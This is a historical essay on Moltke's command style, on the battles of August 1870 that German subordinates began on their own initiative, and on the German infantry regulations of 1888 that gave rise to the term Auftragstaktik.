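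Moltke thought that the staff could and should work out the original assembly of the armies long before the first battle, and that a mistake in it could hardly ever be put right during the campaign. The popular version of his remark leaves out "with any certainty" and "the main hostile force", which makes planning sound nearly useless. His own railway timetables were strict, detailed orders. Trains could keep to them as long as the enemy was too far away to interfere, but a corps that has met the enemy usually cannot keep to a timetable.

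The essay came two years after the Instructions, so it cannot have been their source, though people often quote it as if it were. By 1871 Moltke had tested the belief it describes in two large wars. He returned to that belief in old age, in the opening chapter of his history *The Franco-German War of 1870-71*, where he denied that he had fixed the whole campaign against France beforehand and then carried it out.

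### The directive of 30 August 1870

Moltke wrote one of his clearest directives on the night of 30 August 1870, six weeks into the war with France. That day German troops had surprised part of Marshal MacMahon's army at Beaumont, near the river Meuse, and driven it back to the crossing at Mouzon. Moltke was with the king at Buzancy, about ten miles from the fighting. At eleven that night he still had no reports of where his own corps had ended the day. He knew only that the French had retreated or been beaten everywhere.

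Moltke had two armies to direct: the Third Army under the Prussian Crown Prince, on the German left, and the Army of the Meuse under Crown Prince Albert of Saxony, on the right. The order they received, printed in the German official history of the war, is only a few paragraphs long.

| What Moltke fixed | What he left open |
|---|---|
| Both armies advance early and attack the French wherever they stand on the near side of the Meuse | The hour, the roads and the order of march |
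| They force the French into the narrowest possible space between the river and the Belgian frontier | Where the fighting will take place |
| The Army of the Meuse stops the French escaping to the east, if possible by sending two corps across the river | Which two corps, and where they cross |
| The Third Army turns against the French front and right flank | How many troops go to each |
| Strong artillery on the near bank disturbs French columns in the valley below Mouzon | The number and position of the guns |
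| The troops follow the French into Belgium if the Belgians do not disarm them at once | How far, and with what force |
| Both armies send copies of their own orders to the king's headquarters by eight in the morning | What those orders contain |

The last item shows how Moltke kept informed without making the princes wait for his approval. Their corps could be marching before he had read anything, and he could still intervene if he disliked what he read.

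Wawro (2009), in *Sedan*, summarises Moltke's orders for the next day more specifically. He says the Army of the Meuse was to extend its right wing to the Belgian border, while the Third Army was to push on to Sedan, seize whatever bridges it could, begin crossing, and put troops between Sedan and Paris. The written directive mentions neither Sedan nor the bridges, so Wawro may be including what Moltke or the army headquarters added later. Even in this version, the orders leave the choice of bridges to the troops who reach them.

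A hypothetical staff officer at Buzancy who preferred detailed orders and had the same information at eleven o'clock could have filled in much of the right-hand column of the table below. The table compares an invented example of what he might have written with what happened.

| Invented detail | The position next morning |
|---|---|
| "IV Corps starts at five from its present position." | Headquarters did not know that position when it wrote the order |
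| "At six it attacks the French on the heights opposite Mouzon." | The main French force had left for Sedan during the night |
| "The Bavarians clear the French from the near bank at Remilly." | Almost all the French had already crossed the river or gone |
| "Forty guns open fire at dawn on the camps below Mouzon." | The camps were empty, and the best targets were columns further down the river |
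| "XI Corps builds a bridge at a point to be chosen tonight." | Later that day the Germans found bridges intact at Bazeilles and Donchery |

The first of these lines was a guess. The next three depended on the French staying where they were overnight, although a beaten army had good reason to leave. The bridge order might have done a different kind of harm by keeping a corps busy with pontoons while a usable bridge stood a few miles away. No headquarters could have known about that bridge the night before.

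Parts of Moltke's own text went out of date too. He told the armies to attack the French on the near side of the river, but by morning hardly any were left there. He also suggested that the two corps on the far bank could strike the troops facing Mouzon in the flank and rear. But he had written the first instruction as a condition, "wherever" the enemy stood, and the second as a recommendation, so neither obliged anyone to march to a position the French had left. The instructions that still applied described the result he wanted, which was to keep the French from escaping east and to squeeze them against Belgium.

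By the evening of 31 August the Germans held crossings on both sides of Sedan. They surrounded the town the next day, and the French army surrendered on 2 September with its emperor, Napoleon III. MacMahon had hoped to find temporary refuge at Sedan and spent the 31st there, which gave the two princes a day to work out the details Moltke had omitted. Leaving so much to them would have been riskier if MacMahon had kept marching, but a detailed order based on his position the night before would have been worse.

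### A staff chief among princes

The way Moltke wrote also has a political explanation. He was chief of the general staff, but the king was the commander. Rosseels recounts that in the first months of the 1864 war with Denmark, Field Marshal Wrangel ignored the documents Moltke had introduced and went on attacking fortresses against Moltke's advice. Moltke could do little about it. The king did not allow him to send orders straight to the army commanders until June 1866, and even then they were the king's orders.

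The army commanders who received Moltke's orders were often royal. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes*, a German study of how the modern battlefield developed, quotes Stefan Kaufmann's 1996 argument that Moltke could not count on their obedience. Dynastic considerations influenced who led an army, and a crown prince was almost bound by birth to be sensitive about taking orders. In Kaufmann's view, Moltke sought to secure the commanders' obedience by regularly giving reasons for his decisions and taking care not to intrude on their responsibilities.

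Several of Moltke's messages fit this well, including his explanation to Friedrich Karl in 1866 of why speed mattered. On 30 August 1870 he only recommended that Albert of Saxony send two corps across the Meuse. Albert was heir to the throne of Saxony, an ally that had fought on Austria's side in 1866, so Moltke had good reason to be polite.

But politics cannot explain the rule itself. Moltke set it out in 1858 for imaginary generals in a staff exercise, eight years before he had princes to manage in the field. On the night before Königgrätz, he gave General von Bonin, who was not a prince, permission to act on his own. When he needed two armies to advance in step in 1870, he gave them direct orders, although Prince Friedrich Karl commanded one of them. At Buzancy he had a military reason to write "if possible", since he did not know where the corps were.

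The two explanations mostly account for different parts of what he wrote. Moltke left out roads and hours because he could not know them, and he would have had to do so no matter who led the armies. His position better explains why he sent reasons with his directives. A commander with full authority can name a place and expect his subordinate to go there, as Benedek did with his IV Corps at Königgrätz. Moltke had to persuade the men he directed, so he was more likely to tell them what they would need to know when the plan failed.

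## Battles begun by subordinates, August 1870

France declared war on Prussia on 19 July 1870. By early August Moltke had three German armies near the frontier, with a planned strength of 384,000 men. General von Steinmetz, who had won at Nachod and Skalitz in 1866, led the First Army on the right. Prince Friedrich Karl led the Second in the centre, and the Crown Prince of Prussia led the Third on the left. Moltke meant to bring them together for a great battle at a time of his choosing, but subordinate generals began most of the battles of the next two weeks without asking him.

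| Battle | Who began it | German losses | French losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spicheren, 6 August | Kameke, commanding a division | 4,871 | 4,078 |
| Colombey, 14 August | Von der Goltz, commanding a brigade | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| Vionville, 16 August | Alvensleben, commanding a corps | About 16,000 | About 16,000 |
| Gravelotte and St. Privat, 18 August | The king, but Steinmetz and the Guard Corps attacked before the flanking force was ready | 20,584 | About 13,000 |

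These loss figures come from Moltke's history of the war, which he wrote in 1887 and 1888. The book is kind to his subordinates. According to his nephew's preface, Moltke thought it a duty of "piety and patriotism" to protect the prestige of the army's leading figures. Archibald Forbes, who revised the English translation, noticed that Moltke avoided naming the officers he blamed, except Friedrich Karl. The book's admissions of mistakes are therefore better evidence than its praise.

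### Spicheren, 6 August

Moltke had hoped to trap the main French army just behind the border. In Sonnenberger's account, the Second Army was to hold the French in front while Steinmetz struck their flank and rear. On 3 August Moltke telegraphed Steinmetz to concentrate at Tholey the next day, adding that he intended both armies to fight the battle together. Steinmetz then marched straight towards the French. His columns blocked roads assigned to the Second Army and cut its leading troops off from its main body.

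Steinmetz had some excuse, because he knew where he was supposed to be but not why staying there mattered. The telegram that Sonnenberger quotes contains nothing about the French flank, and headquarters did not tell Steinmetz its further plans until after the battle, since those plans still depended on events.

On 6 August one of his divisions, the 14th under General von Kameke, reached Saarbrücken towards noon. The French had left the heights just across the river Saar during the night, and Kameke wanted to seize them to protect the columns crossing behind him. When two squadrons of German cavalry rode up, they came under fire from the next ridge, at Spicheren. The French had been falling back, so Kameke assumed he had found their rear-guard. He had been promised reinforcements and attacked at once.

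Kameke had found General Frossard's entire corps, dug in on steep wooded slopes with a cliff called the Red Hill in the middle. Only one of his two brigades had arrived, and he sent it against both French flanks. By four o'clock his division was spread over three and a half miles, with its left beaten back and its right hard pressed. General von François, the commander of the leading brigade, had climbed the Red Hill with his men and died there of five bullet wounds.

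Other generals saved the attack. General von Goeben of VIII Corps sent his 16th Division, and Constantin von Alvensleben, who commanded III Corps in the Second Army, sent all the troops he could. Two of their subordinates had started towards the firing before these orders reached them. Two batteries arriving by train from Königsberg went straight to the battlefield. By the usual count, about 37,000 Germans fought 29,000 French that day, although Moltke says that the Germans never had as many men as the French at any one time. Frossard retreated after dark.

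The arrival of help also caused confusion. Battalions and companies from different units became mixed up, and three senior generals arrived one after another and took command in turn. The 13th Division did not help at all. By one o'clock it was about four miles from the French left, but Moltke thought its men could not hear the guns through the woods. It eventually camped where its corps commander had told it to that morning. Moltke believed that a determined attack by this division would have ended the battle.

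In his history, Moltke rejected the complaint that Spicheren had upset a better plan. He argued that a victory nearly always fits a strategic plan, and that this one had stopped Frossard from withdrawing unharmed and brought the Germans into contact with the main French army. But Sonnenberger points out that Moltke had criticised the frontier battles in a paper written shortly after the war, and that the general staff left this criticism out of its published case study. The earlier paper is probably closer to what he thought in 1870. Even so, the trap might have failed, since Frossard had already retreated once without waiting for permission.

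Steinmetz's use of the roads did the lasting damage. On 11 August the king's headquarters moved up between the First and Second Armies, and Moltke began to give each corps specific orders. Friedrich Karl, who had not caused the trouble, also lost much of his freedom.

### Wörth, the same day

About forty miles to the south-east, the Third Army also fought a battle its commander did not want. A small fight at Wörth had stopped after half an hour, but its gunfire was the signal for a Bavarian corps to advance. General von Kirchbach's V Corps then heard firing to the north and south, and attacked the French centre to keep Marshal MacMahon from using his whole force against one of its neighbours.

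The Crown Prince sent orders to do nothing that would bring on a battle. By then Kirchbach could not break off without serious harm, so he went on fighting on his own responsibility. The Bavarians received the same order and obeyed it, which took away the support Kirchbach needed on his right. Kirchbach's V Corps would have been in less danger if every corps had obeyed, or if none had. The Bavarians later rejoined the battle, and by five o'clock the French were in flight.

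The Germans lost more than 10,000 men. They could not pursue the French immediately, because the cavalry division was still in its quarters in the rear and did not arrive until nine in the evening. It caught up with the French rear-guard the next day, but had no infantry and could go no further. MacMahon's beaten troops escaped, and most of them later joined the army that surrendered at Sedan.

### Colombey, 14 August

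Eight days later the First Army stood east of the fortress of Metz. Marshal Bazaine, who had taken over the main French army from the emperor, was moving it west through the city and across the Moselle toward Verdun. Moltke could not be sure that the French were leaving. He had kept two corps of the Second Army south of Metz to strike the French flank if they turned on the First Army. He had not planned for the First Army to attack, because the guns of the fortress would protect the French from any pursuit.

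At about four in the afternoon General von der Goltz, whose brigade was part of the advance guard of VII Corps, saw the French withdrawing and attacked them. He took the village of Colombey, but the French columns turned back in much greater strength. General von Manteuffel had kept two divisions of I Corps ready to move since his outposts first reported the withdrawal, and he brought them in on the right. General von Wrangel's division of the Second Army had already made camp after a hard march, but he set off again with it when he heard of the fighting.

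Moltke admitted that small forces had attacked far larger ones without immediate support, and that this could have been dangerous against more energetic French commanders. The French Imperial Guard stood close behind the corps doing most of the fighting but did not help it. By nightfall the Germans had driven the French back under the guns of Metz.

Von der Goltz's attack was much too weak for the force it met, and the Germans lost more men than the French, but the battle helped Moltke. It interrupted the retreat of an enemy he did not want to lose, and gave the Second and Third Armies another day to cross the Moselle. Von der Goltz could hardly have asked for orders first, because the French would have been gone by the time an answer came.

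### Vionville, 16 August

Friedrich Karl's headquarters then wrongly concluded that there would be no more serious fighting near the Moselle, and sent most of the Second Army west towards the river Meuse. It ordered only III Corps and X Corps to turn north, towards the road from Metz to Verdun. Alvensleben, whose III Corps was nearer, feared missing the French and set out after a short night's rest.

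Nearly the whole French army was still there. Wagons had blocked the roads out of Metz, and Bazaine had put off the march until the afternoon so that his right wing could catch up. At nine o'clock German shells surprised the French cavalry in camp near Vionville. An hour later Alvensleben's 5th Division ran into strong French infantry. His 6th Division was marching to cut the northern road to Verdun when it reached a height from which its officers could see the situation.

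Alvensleben had expected a rear-guard, but his single corps, perhaps 30,000 men, now faced an army of five corps. He attacked it. His troops took Vionville by half past eleven and then Flavigny, the next village. By two o'clock his line was more than four miles long, the infantry had almost run out of ammunition, and he had no battalion or battery left in reserve. He had kept attacking partly to hide how few men he had.

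When the French prepared to retake Vionville, General von Bredow charged them with six squadrons, about 800 horsemen. They rode through two lines of infantry and guns before French cavalry surrounded them, and only half came back. The French gave up the attack on the village.

X Corps began to arrive after three. Its commander, General von Voigts-Rhetz, had carried the news of the Austrian camps to Moltke in 1866. He heard the guns, rode ahead to see for himself and sent orders back to his troops. His artillery arrived first. One of his brigades, under General von Wedell, marched 28 miles and then attacked the right wing of the French line. It lost 72 of its 95 officers and more than half of its 4,546 men.

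Bazaine made Alvensleben's task easier. Bazaine could have fought his way through to Verdun while he outnumbered the Germans, but he seemed more afraid of being cut off from Metz and kept sending reserves to his left, where a German attack was very unlikely. Friedrich Karl reached the field late in the day and at seven ordered a general attack by troops who were exhausted and short of ammunition. The attack gained nothing, and Moltke openly disapproves of it in his history.

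News of the battle reached the king's headquarters at about noon, three hours after it began. An order from there could not have reached Alvensleben until the afternoon, by which time Bazaine might have been marching again. Alvensleben's orders had sent him to the Verdun road, and blocking it became more important once he knew that the whole French army wanted to use it. He had misjudged the enemy, but his attack served the purpose of his orders. The battle led Moltke to change his plan and turn the Second Army back from the Meuse to shut Bazaine's army in at Metz.

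### Gravelotte and St. Privat, 18 August

On 17 August Prussian headquarters forbade any attack while the corps were still arriving. Bazaine had drawn back to a line of hills about seven miles long, west of Metz. His left overlooked the deep ravine of the Mance and had trenches, gun positions and fortified farms. The corps on his right, at St. Privat, lacked the engineers and equipment to fortify its open flank, yet Bazaine held the Imperial Guard in reserve behind his left.

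Moltke wanted the First Army to keep the French left busy while the Second went around their right. He told Steinmetz not to begin his frontal attack until the Second Army was ready to join in. Moltke thought the two sides were about equal, with some 180,000 men each. Forbes objected that Moltke's count left out the German cavalry, gunners and officers, and estimated about 232,000 Germans against 133,000 French.

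General von Manstein made the first premature attack of the day while following the orders he had. Friedrich Karl had told Manstein's IX Corps to open fire with a large force of artillery if it found the French right wing near Verneville. New reports showed that the French line extended further north, so the prince decided that Manstein should wait for the Guard Corps. While the new order was on its way, Manstein saw a quiet French camp, took it for the end of the line and opened fire at noon. His guns came under fire from the front, flank and rear. One battery lost 45 gunners, and the French captured two guns.

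When the king's headquarters heard this firing, it allowed Steinmetz to begin an artillery bombardment, but no more. French riflemen in the woods were hitting his gunners, so German infantry went forward to clear them. At three o'clock they stormed St. Hubert, a farm just below the main French position. From Gravelotte, the French looked beaten, because their outlying farms were burning and most of their guns had stopped firing.

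At four Steinmetz ordered a new attack. He sent four batteries and a cavalry division through the ravine, and the French began firing much more heavily as soon as the head of the column appeared. Only two of the batteries stayed in action. The French were under cover, so the cavalry found no target and rode back through the ravine under fire from all sides. French skirmishers followed, and some of their bullets reached the king's staff.

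About two hours later the king himself ordered the First Army to attack again, and gave Steinmetz II Corps, which had been marching since two in the morning. Its leading battalions came within a few hundred paces of the French line. Others ran into the remains of earlier attacks, and in the dark the men could not tell friend from enemy. In his history, Moltke blamed himself, as chief of the general staff, for permitting this attack so late in the evening. But Fritz Hoenig, a German military writer who revisited the ground and questioned men who had fought there, says in *Twenty Four Hours Of Moltke’s Strategy* that Moltke objected.

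On the other wing, the Guard Corps began the afternoon carefully. General von Pape, who led its 1st Division, saw that if he turned east he would expose his flank to the French in the village of Ste. Marie. He waited for the Saxon corps on his left, and at half past three the two corps took the village together. But at a quarter past five the Prince of Württemberg, who commanded the Guard, decided to attack the French right, although the Saxons were still marching round the end of the French line and could not be in position for at least another hour.

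The Guard advanced up a bare slope towards St. Privat, which the German artillery had hardly touched. In half an hour five battalions lost all their officers. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* quotes Friedrich Engels's calculation, from official figures, that 15,000 attackers lost 5,114 men and nearly all their officers in at most two hours. The survivors halted 600 to 800 paces short of the French villages. Towards seven the Saxons arrived from the north, and 24 batteries set St. Privat on fire. The Germans took it in a combined assault at about eight.

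That success decided the battle, and the king's headquarters played no part in its final stages. According to Hoenig, headquarters had no contact with Friedrich Karl after about five o'clock and learned of his victory only during the night.

### Marching to the sound of the guns

Kameke, von der Goltz and Alvensleben would probably all have lost if they had fought alone. The troops who helped them often belonged to another corps, and sometimes to another army, so no single general below the king could have ordered them all to come. Their officers acted on a shared belief that a unit within reach of a battle should join it. Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, notes that junior officers in these wars tended not to wait long for orders when a neighbouring unit seemed to need support.

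The army had rewarded this behaviour. Alvensleben had marched towards the guns without orders at Königgrätz, and Sonnenberger reports that it won him the Pour le Mérite, Prussia's highest decoration for bravery. By 1870 he commanded III Corps, where Friedrich Karl had encouraged officers after 1858 to act on their own responsibility. Not all officers acted this way, however. On the eve of Gravelotte, Goeben wrote that people often said "No step without an order!", while he kept telling his generals to act independently.

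The habit also made officers readier to take risks. A general who expects his neighbours to come can attack with one brigade, as Kameke did, and his attack then forces them to come. But they can help only if they know he is fighting. The 13th Division at Spicheren was close enough to win the battle but seems not to have heard it.

French generals were slow to help one another, which gave German reinforcements time to arrive. At Spicheren, Frossard had three other corps within nine to nineteen miles. Three divisions set out to help him, but only two arrived, both after the fighting had ended. At St. Privat, Marshal Canrobert waited for a Guard division that Bazaine had sent at three o'clock. It had little more than four miles to cover, but left the direct road and arrived after the village had fallen. French troops fought hard in all these battles, and at Colombey they turned back into the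 fight at once. If their generals had gone to one another's aid as readily as the Germans did, Kameke's brigade and Alvensleben's corps might have been destroyed before help could reach them.

### Steinmetz

Steinmetz is the best test of where initiative stops being useful. He had as much initiative as anyone, as he showed at Skalitz in 1866. In August 1870 he took roads that Moltke had assigned to others, and he became passive after Moltke began to supervise him more closely. Sonnenberger describes how Steinmetz concealed the location of his headquarters to protect his independence. This weakened the reporting that Moltke's method relied on.

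His attack at Gravelotte also met neither of the later German conditions for departing from an order. The situation had not fundamentally changed, because he was wrong to believe that the French were collapsing. He could also have asked the king's staff, which was near enough to come under fire from the French counter-attack. He knew that he was supposed to wait for the Second Army. Sending cavalry through a ravine added nothing to the pressure that his guns and the infantry at St. Hubert were already putting on the French left, so he could not have justified it by his task of keeping the French busy there.

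Kameke, Alvensleben and Steinmetz each mistook a strong French force for a retreating or beaten one. Only Alvensleben's attack still made sense once the mistake came to light, because the road needed blocking whether a rear-guard or an army stood on it. Kameke's attack made sense only against a rear-guard, and he could have waited for the rest of his division. Steinmetz's made sense only if the French were already giving way. The Guard's frontal attack at St. Privat was also premature, because the Saxons were about to arrive on the French flank.

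On 19 August the king approved a reorganisation of the armies that placed Steinmetz's corps under Friedrich Karl for the siege of Metz. He later removed Steinmetz from command. Sonnenberger finds that the general staff, in its case study of these weeks, criticised Steinmetz only for the hidden headquarters. He thinks the staff wanted to encourage initiative without making officers afraid of being judged in hindsight. That was a reasonable aim for a textbook, but it meant officers had no clear account of what Steinmetz had done wrong.

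### Woide and the critics

The Russian general Karl Woide made the boldest case for the subordinates. He wrote a two-volume study of the causes of victory and defeat in 1870, then a short book about the initiative of subordinate leaders, published in German in 1895. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023), an essay by the retired Greek general Panagiotis Gkartzonikas, calls him the first neutral observer to credit the German victory to the "officially recognized and obligatory independence of the subordinate leaders". Woide thought the French knew so little of this independence that it struck them like a newly perfected weapon.

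Woide called initiative a double-edged sword and warned against confusing it with a rage to attack anywhere or with simply marching towards gunfire. He thought a subordinate should first assess the situation and then act for the common purpose. A subordinate who did this well could anticipate the orders he was about to receive. Woide wanted the whole army to treat initiative as a professional duty with defined limits, and by that standard he could praise Alvensleben and condemn Steinmetz.

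Woide was right that the two armies differed in this respect, but they also differed in many others. French regiments had left for the frontier without their reservists or much of their equipment, and French staff officers had maps of Germany but none of France. The Germans had more men overall. Moltke repeatedly gave his artillery much of the credit, above all at Colombey, where battery commanders hurried their guns forward without waiting for infantry to protect them. Initiative helped here too, but it would have achieved less with worse guns or fewer men.

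German critics saw disorder in the same battles. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes*, drawing on Leistenschneider, describes their complaint that commanders could hardly launch a united attack any more, because units entered battle a few at a time and scattered over the field. The critics blamed junior leaders for unauthorised acts that endangered the outcome and added to the losses. Under fire, companies dissolved into swarms of riflemen that officers could not control, and one term used at the time compared these swarms to porridge.

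Some of this disorder came from the difference in rifles rather than from initiative. The French chassepot had a longer range than the Prussian needle-gun, so German soldiers who lay still came under fire from men they could not hit. The same study cites the historian Kühlich's view that many went forward to escape this helplessness and get close enough to shoot back, more than from eagerness to fight. Giving their captains less freedom would not have solved that problem.

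The critics had a better case about Gravelotte, and may even have understated it. Hoenig complained in 1891 that earlier German writers had given confused or incomplete accounts of the battle, mostly to spare the feelings of the men involved. He found a "lamentable number of tactical mistakes and omissions" and described three panics among German troops in and around the ravine. But he admired Moltke, and considered these the greatest hours of Moltke's career.

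Count Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of the general staff, objected to where the reinforcements went. According to Freytag-Loringhoven's introduction to Schlieffen's *Cannae* (1931), Schlieffen judged the subordinate leaders of 1866 and 1870 severely, and not always fairly. He wanted the neighbouring columns to march on and attack the enemy's flank and rear while part of the army fought at the front. Spicheren supports his view to some extent. Most of the reinforcements joined a frontal attack with heavy losses, while the division that could have cut the French line of retreat stood idle beyond their flank. But Kameke needed help within a few hours, and troops sent on a long march round the French might have arrived after he had been beaten.

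Vionville is Woide's best evidence. Alvensleben and the generals who joined him stopped a French army that their own headquarters had lost track of, and no order to do so could have reached them in time. Colombey is weaker evidence for him, because a bolder French commander could have punished the attack. At Spicheren the Germans won a battle they did not need to fight that day, and at Gravelotte they lost thousands of men attacking across the ravine without breaking the French left.

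Tighter control would not have prevented all of these losses. Manstein opened fire too early because he was carrying out an order that Friedrich Karl had already decided to change. Friedrich Karl himself ordered the last attack at Vionville, and the king sent II Corps into the ravine at dusk.

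## The drill regulations of 1888 and 1906

A year after Moltke's Instructions gave generals more freedom, German captains, lieutenants and sergeants in France were also making their own decisions, because enemy fire kept breaking up the formations in which their superiors could direct them. The army did not give these junior leaders a rule until 1888, and it confirmed that rule in 1906, after German officers had argued for years about how much freedom a company under fire could use.

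### The memorandum of 1861

Moltke had expected firearms to change the way armies fought. In *Memorandum zur Wirkung der verbesserten Feuerwaffen auf die Taktik*, written in April 1861, he worked out what rifled guns and the needle-gun would do to troops in the open. No army had yet fought a war with weapons this good, so he reasoned from their range, accuracy and rate of fire.

Prussia's rifled field gun could hit a group of men or a single enemy gun with at least one shot in two for as far as the gunners could see the target clearly, about 2,500 paces (1,900 metres). Moltke concluded that troops in close formation could not stand still within that distance, and that on an open plain only moving or spreading out would protect them. The needle-gun was accurate to about 600 paces (450 metres) and fired very quickly. Within that range, even scattered men could not hold out if they stood still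 without cover.

But troops who keep moving give up most of their own fire, and they usually block the fire of the guns behind them. Moltke estimated that the two leading platoons of a waiting battalion could fire about 1,000 bullets at advancing infantry before the attackers reached them. Attacking a position had therefore become much harder than defending it. He wanted Prussian troops to let the enemy attack first, and to advance once losses and exhaustion had worn the enemy down.

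Moltke advised commanders to hold the front with few troops and keep most of them well back, ready to face an enemy who came round the flank. He warned that leaders lose control of their men as soon as they break into a village. He thought the regulations should not forbid every advance across open ground against an enemy in cover. He wanted each senior leader to understand for himself what such an attack involved, but he did not discuss how much freedom a captain should have. Nine years later the Guard lost a third of its attacking infantry in an advance of this kind at St. Privat.

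### From the battalion to the swarm

When troops had to charge across open ground, Moltke recommended sending skirmishers ahead at a run, with company columns close behind. The army had introduced the company column in its regulations of 1847. Sonnenberger thinks those regulations made tactics more mechanical on the whole, but the company column had the opposite effect.

Until then the battalion column, about 1,000 men under a major, had been the main unit of battle. According to *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes*, following Leistenschneider, a captain had been little more than a superior platoon leader. The new regulations let the battalion split into company columns of about 250 men, at first only as an exception for broken country. Each captain now ran part of the battle himself. Senior officers complained that this made the fighting harder to control. Their complaint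 was reasonable, because a major now had to coordinate four columns instead of moving one, and he needed better-trained captains.

In 1869 the army made the company column its main fighting formation, and within about a year French breech-loaders had made it unusable. The columns broke up into the loose swarms that German critics complained of. Engels thought the soldiers had found the only way of fighting that worked, which was to spread out and cross the zone of fire at a run, and that they had done so against their officers' resistance.

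As firearms improved, the number of men who could fight within earshot of one officer and survive shrank from a battalion to a company, and then to a platoon or less. Each time, someone of lower rank had to decide when the men should run, lie down or shoot, whether or not the army approved. The swarms of 1870 are the best evidence that firepower drove this change, because they formed in battle nearly twenty years before the regulations made them the main formation.

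Firepower alone cannot explain why the German army responded by allowing more freedom. Other European armies faced the same rifles and kept using outdated infantry tactics in 1870 and for years afterwards. The French later prescribed a detailed attack procedure. An army that had to spread its men out could still try to drill the looser line as strictly as the old column, and many German officers wanted to.

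### The dispute over standard tactics

The Prussian infantry regulations, which applied to all German troops after 1871, stayed much the same until 1888. Meanwhile, one school of officers wanted the army to choose the best forms of attack, write them down and drill every unit in them. The best-known advocates of this Normaltaktik, or standard tactics, were the generals Wilhelm von Scherff and Albert von Boguslawski.

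Much of their case rested on soldiers' fear. According to *Infantry Doctrine-4*, part of a web history of German infantry before 1914, Scherff concluded that soldiers would overcome their fear only under close supervision. A man who is too frightened to think may still do what he has practised many times. The school also wanted to concentrate the fire of many rifles at one place and time, which is difficult if every captain chooses his own formation and pace. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, Stahel quotes a supporter who wrote that even under excellent generals and ideally trained junior leaders, "the troops would ultimately achieve little" without familiar formations and firm rules for controlling fire. The army therefore had to drill every unit in the same formations and rules in peacetime.

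Stahel thinks these worries were reasonable. The officers who held them were willing to accept some initiative within narrow limits, but could not see how an increasingly complicated attack could succeed if its units directed themselves. They also feared that officers would claim more independence than anyone had meant to give them, as Steinmetz had already done in 1870.

General Sigismund von Schlichting led the other side. He argued that the range, speed and accuracy of the new rifles had made the old formations unusable, and that riflemen should spread out, use the terrain and fire at will. Each soldier would need much more thorough training. Leistenschneider sums up the reformers' aim as "freedom of form", but they combined it with strict obedience to the superior's intention. Schlichting and Blume also warned against treating independence as an absolute rule, because a superior sometimes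 has to restrict his subordinates.

The reformers' best argument in 1888 was that nobody knew enough to write a standard attack. The army had only just begun to issue magazine rifles and had no experience of them in battle. Results from the firing range could not show how well frightened men would shoot. Any standard attack would have been a guess, drilled into every company. *Das neue Exerzierreglement für die Infanterie*, a 1906 article in the magazine *Die Grenzboten*, added that a fixed scheme would have let officers stop worrying about the problem, whereas their freedom forced them to keep experimenting.

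This is a good reason for an army not to prescribe one form of attack, but it does not prove that a lieutenant under fire will find a better one. Scherff's point about frightened soldiers therefore still needed an answer.

### Regiments in depth

The reformers' answer to the complaint that nobody could control the fighting any more was to change where units stood in relation to each other.

In the old order of battle, all the units under one commander stood side by side in a line. Suppose a brigade has two regiments of three battalions each. The first regiment forms the front line, and the second forms another line behind it. Once the front line is fighting, its colonel has no troops left in reserve. He can take over one company in person, but that is a captain's job. Any reinforcements have to come from the second regiment, which mixes the men of the two regiments.

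In the new order, each regiment took a narrower front and placed its battalions one behind another. In the same brigade, the regiments now stand side by side, each with two battalions forward and one in reserve. When a threat appears on the left, the colonel on that side can send his own third battalion. Spohn's case of Cherry Hill depends on this arrangement, because without a reserve battalion the colonel would have had no task to give.

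The brigade likewise divided its task between its regiments, each regiment divided its share among its battalions, and so on down to the platoons, so that each leader had a clearly defined task. According to Leistenschneider, this greatly strengthened the commanders above the captain. The reform that gave junior leaders more freedom therefore also restored some of the control over the battle that colonels and brigadiers had largely lost in 1870.

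### The regulation of 1888

The new infantry regulation appeared on 1 September 1888. The French war ministry published a translation the same year, titled *Règlement sur les manoeuvres pour l'infanterie allemande approuvé le 1er Septembre 1888*. One surviving copy belonged to Philippe Pétain, the future marshal.

Schlichting wrote the core of the 1888 regulation's second part, which covered combat. It made the swarm of skirmishers the infantry's main form of fighting. A strong firing line had to get close enough to the enemy for its fire to be destructive. Once it had won superiority of fire, everyone was to press forward and storm the position. The regulation left the details to the officers, and a sentence emphasized with spaced type forbade anyone to reduce the attack to a more detailed scheme.

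Leaders of platoons, and even of the small groups within them, now had some choice about how to fight. These were lieutenants and non-commissioned officers. The army also expected private soldiers to take over when their leaders fell. *Entstehung und Folgen des modernen Gefechtsfeldes* sets out the rules that went with this freedom:

- A superior had a duty to give orders, and his subordinates had a duty to report to him.
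- Orders had to pass through each level of command in turn. A general could bypass a colonel and give orders to a major only in exceptional cases, such as a mistake in carrying out the task or an unforeseen change in the situation.
- The fixed words of command, which leave the soldier no choice at all, were now for groups and platoons in battle, and occasionally for a company.

Leistenschneider distinguishes the discipline this required from the older kind, which broke a soldier's will and taught him to wait for a command. Under the new discipline, each man tries with all his energy to achieve what his superior wants, so the discipline still works after the superior has been shot. It does not allow him to choose which orders to obey, which Leistenschneider calls disobedience and a serious danger to the whole system.

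Historians disagree about how decisive the regulation was. Stahel writes that it "brooked no further compromise" and committed the army to independence. In *Wissen und Krieg* (2026), a study of how the German army learned tactics between 1888 and 1926, Stachelbeck agrees that the regulation laid the foundation for making Auftragstaktik binding on the whole army. But he describes the army's reforms, including Schlichting's regulation, as gradual and full of compromises between old and new.

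Stachelbeck's description seems better. The regulations kept the old company and battalion columns for drill. According to *Infantry Doctrine-4*, the emperor threatened serious reprimands in his foreword for violations of the parts on formal drill and parades, while misunderstandings of the part on combat would only be corrected in training.

### How the method got its name

The 1888 regulation introduced the method before it had its present name. Stachelbeck traces the first appearance of "Auftragstaktik" in military journalism to an 1892 article by Boguslawski in the *Militär-Wochenblatt*, the army's weekly paper. At first, mainly opponents of the method used the word.

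Boguslawski wanted a standard tactics, and the name "Auftragstaktik" presented the reformers' idea as a rival to it. This may explain why a method of leadership is called a kind of tactics. The alternative name "Auftragsverfahren" fits the method better.

The word caught on slowly. Even the army's main command manual of 1933 does not use it, and refers instead to the independence of subordinate leaders. Boguslawski's article rules out the conclusion of some later writers that German generals invented the word after the Second World War, but the mistake is understandable if one looks only in official manuals.

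### South Africa and Manchuria

German troops received a new magazine rifle with smokeless powder in about 1890, after the 1888 regulation took effect. Smoke from the old powder had revealed a soldier's position at his first shot. Now he could stay hidden for much longer. During the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, soldiers began to speak of the "emptiness of the battlefield".

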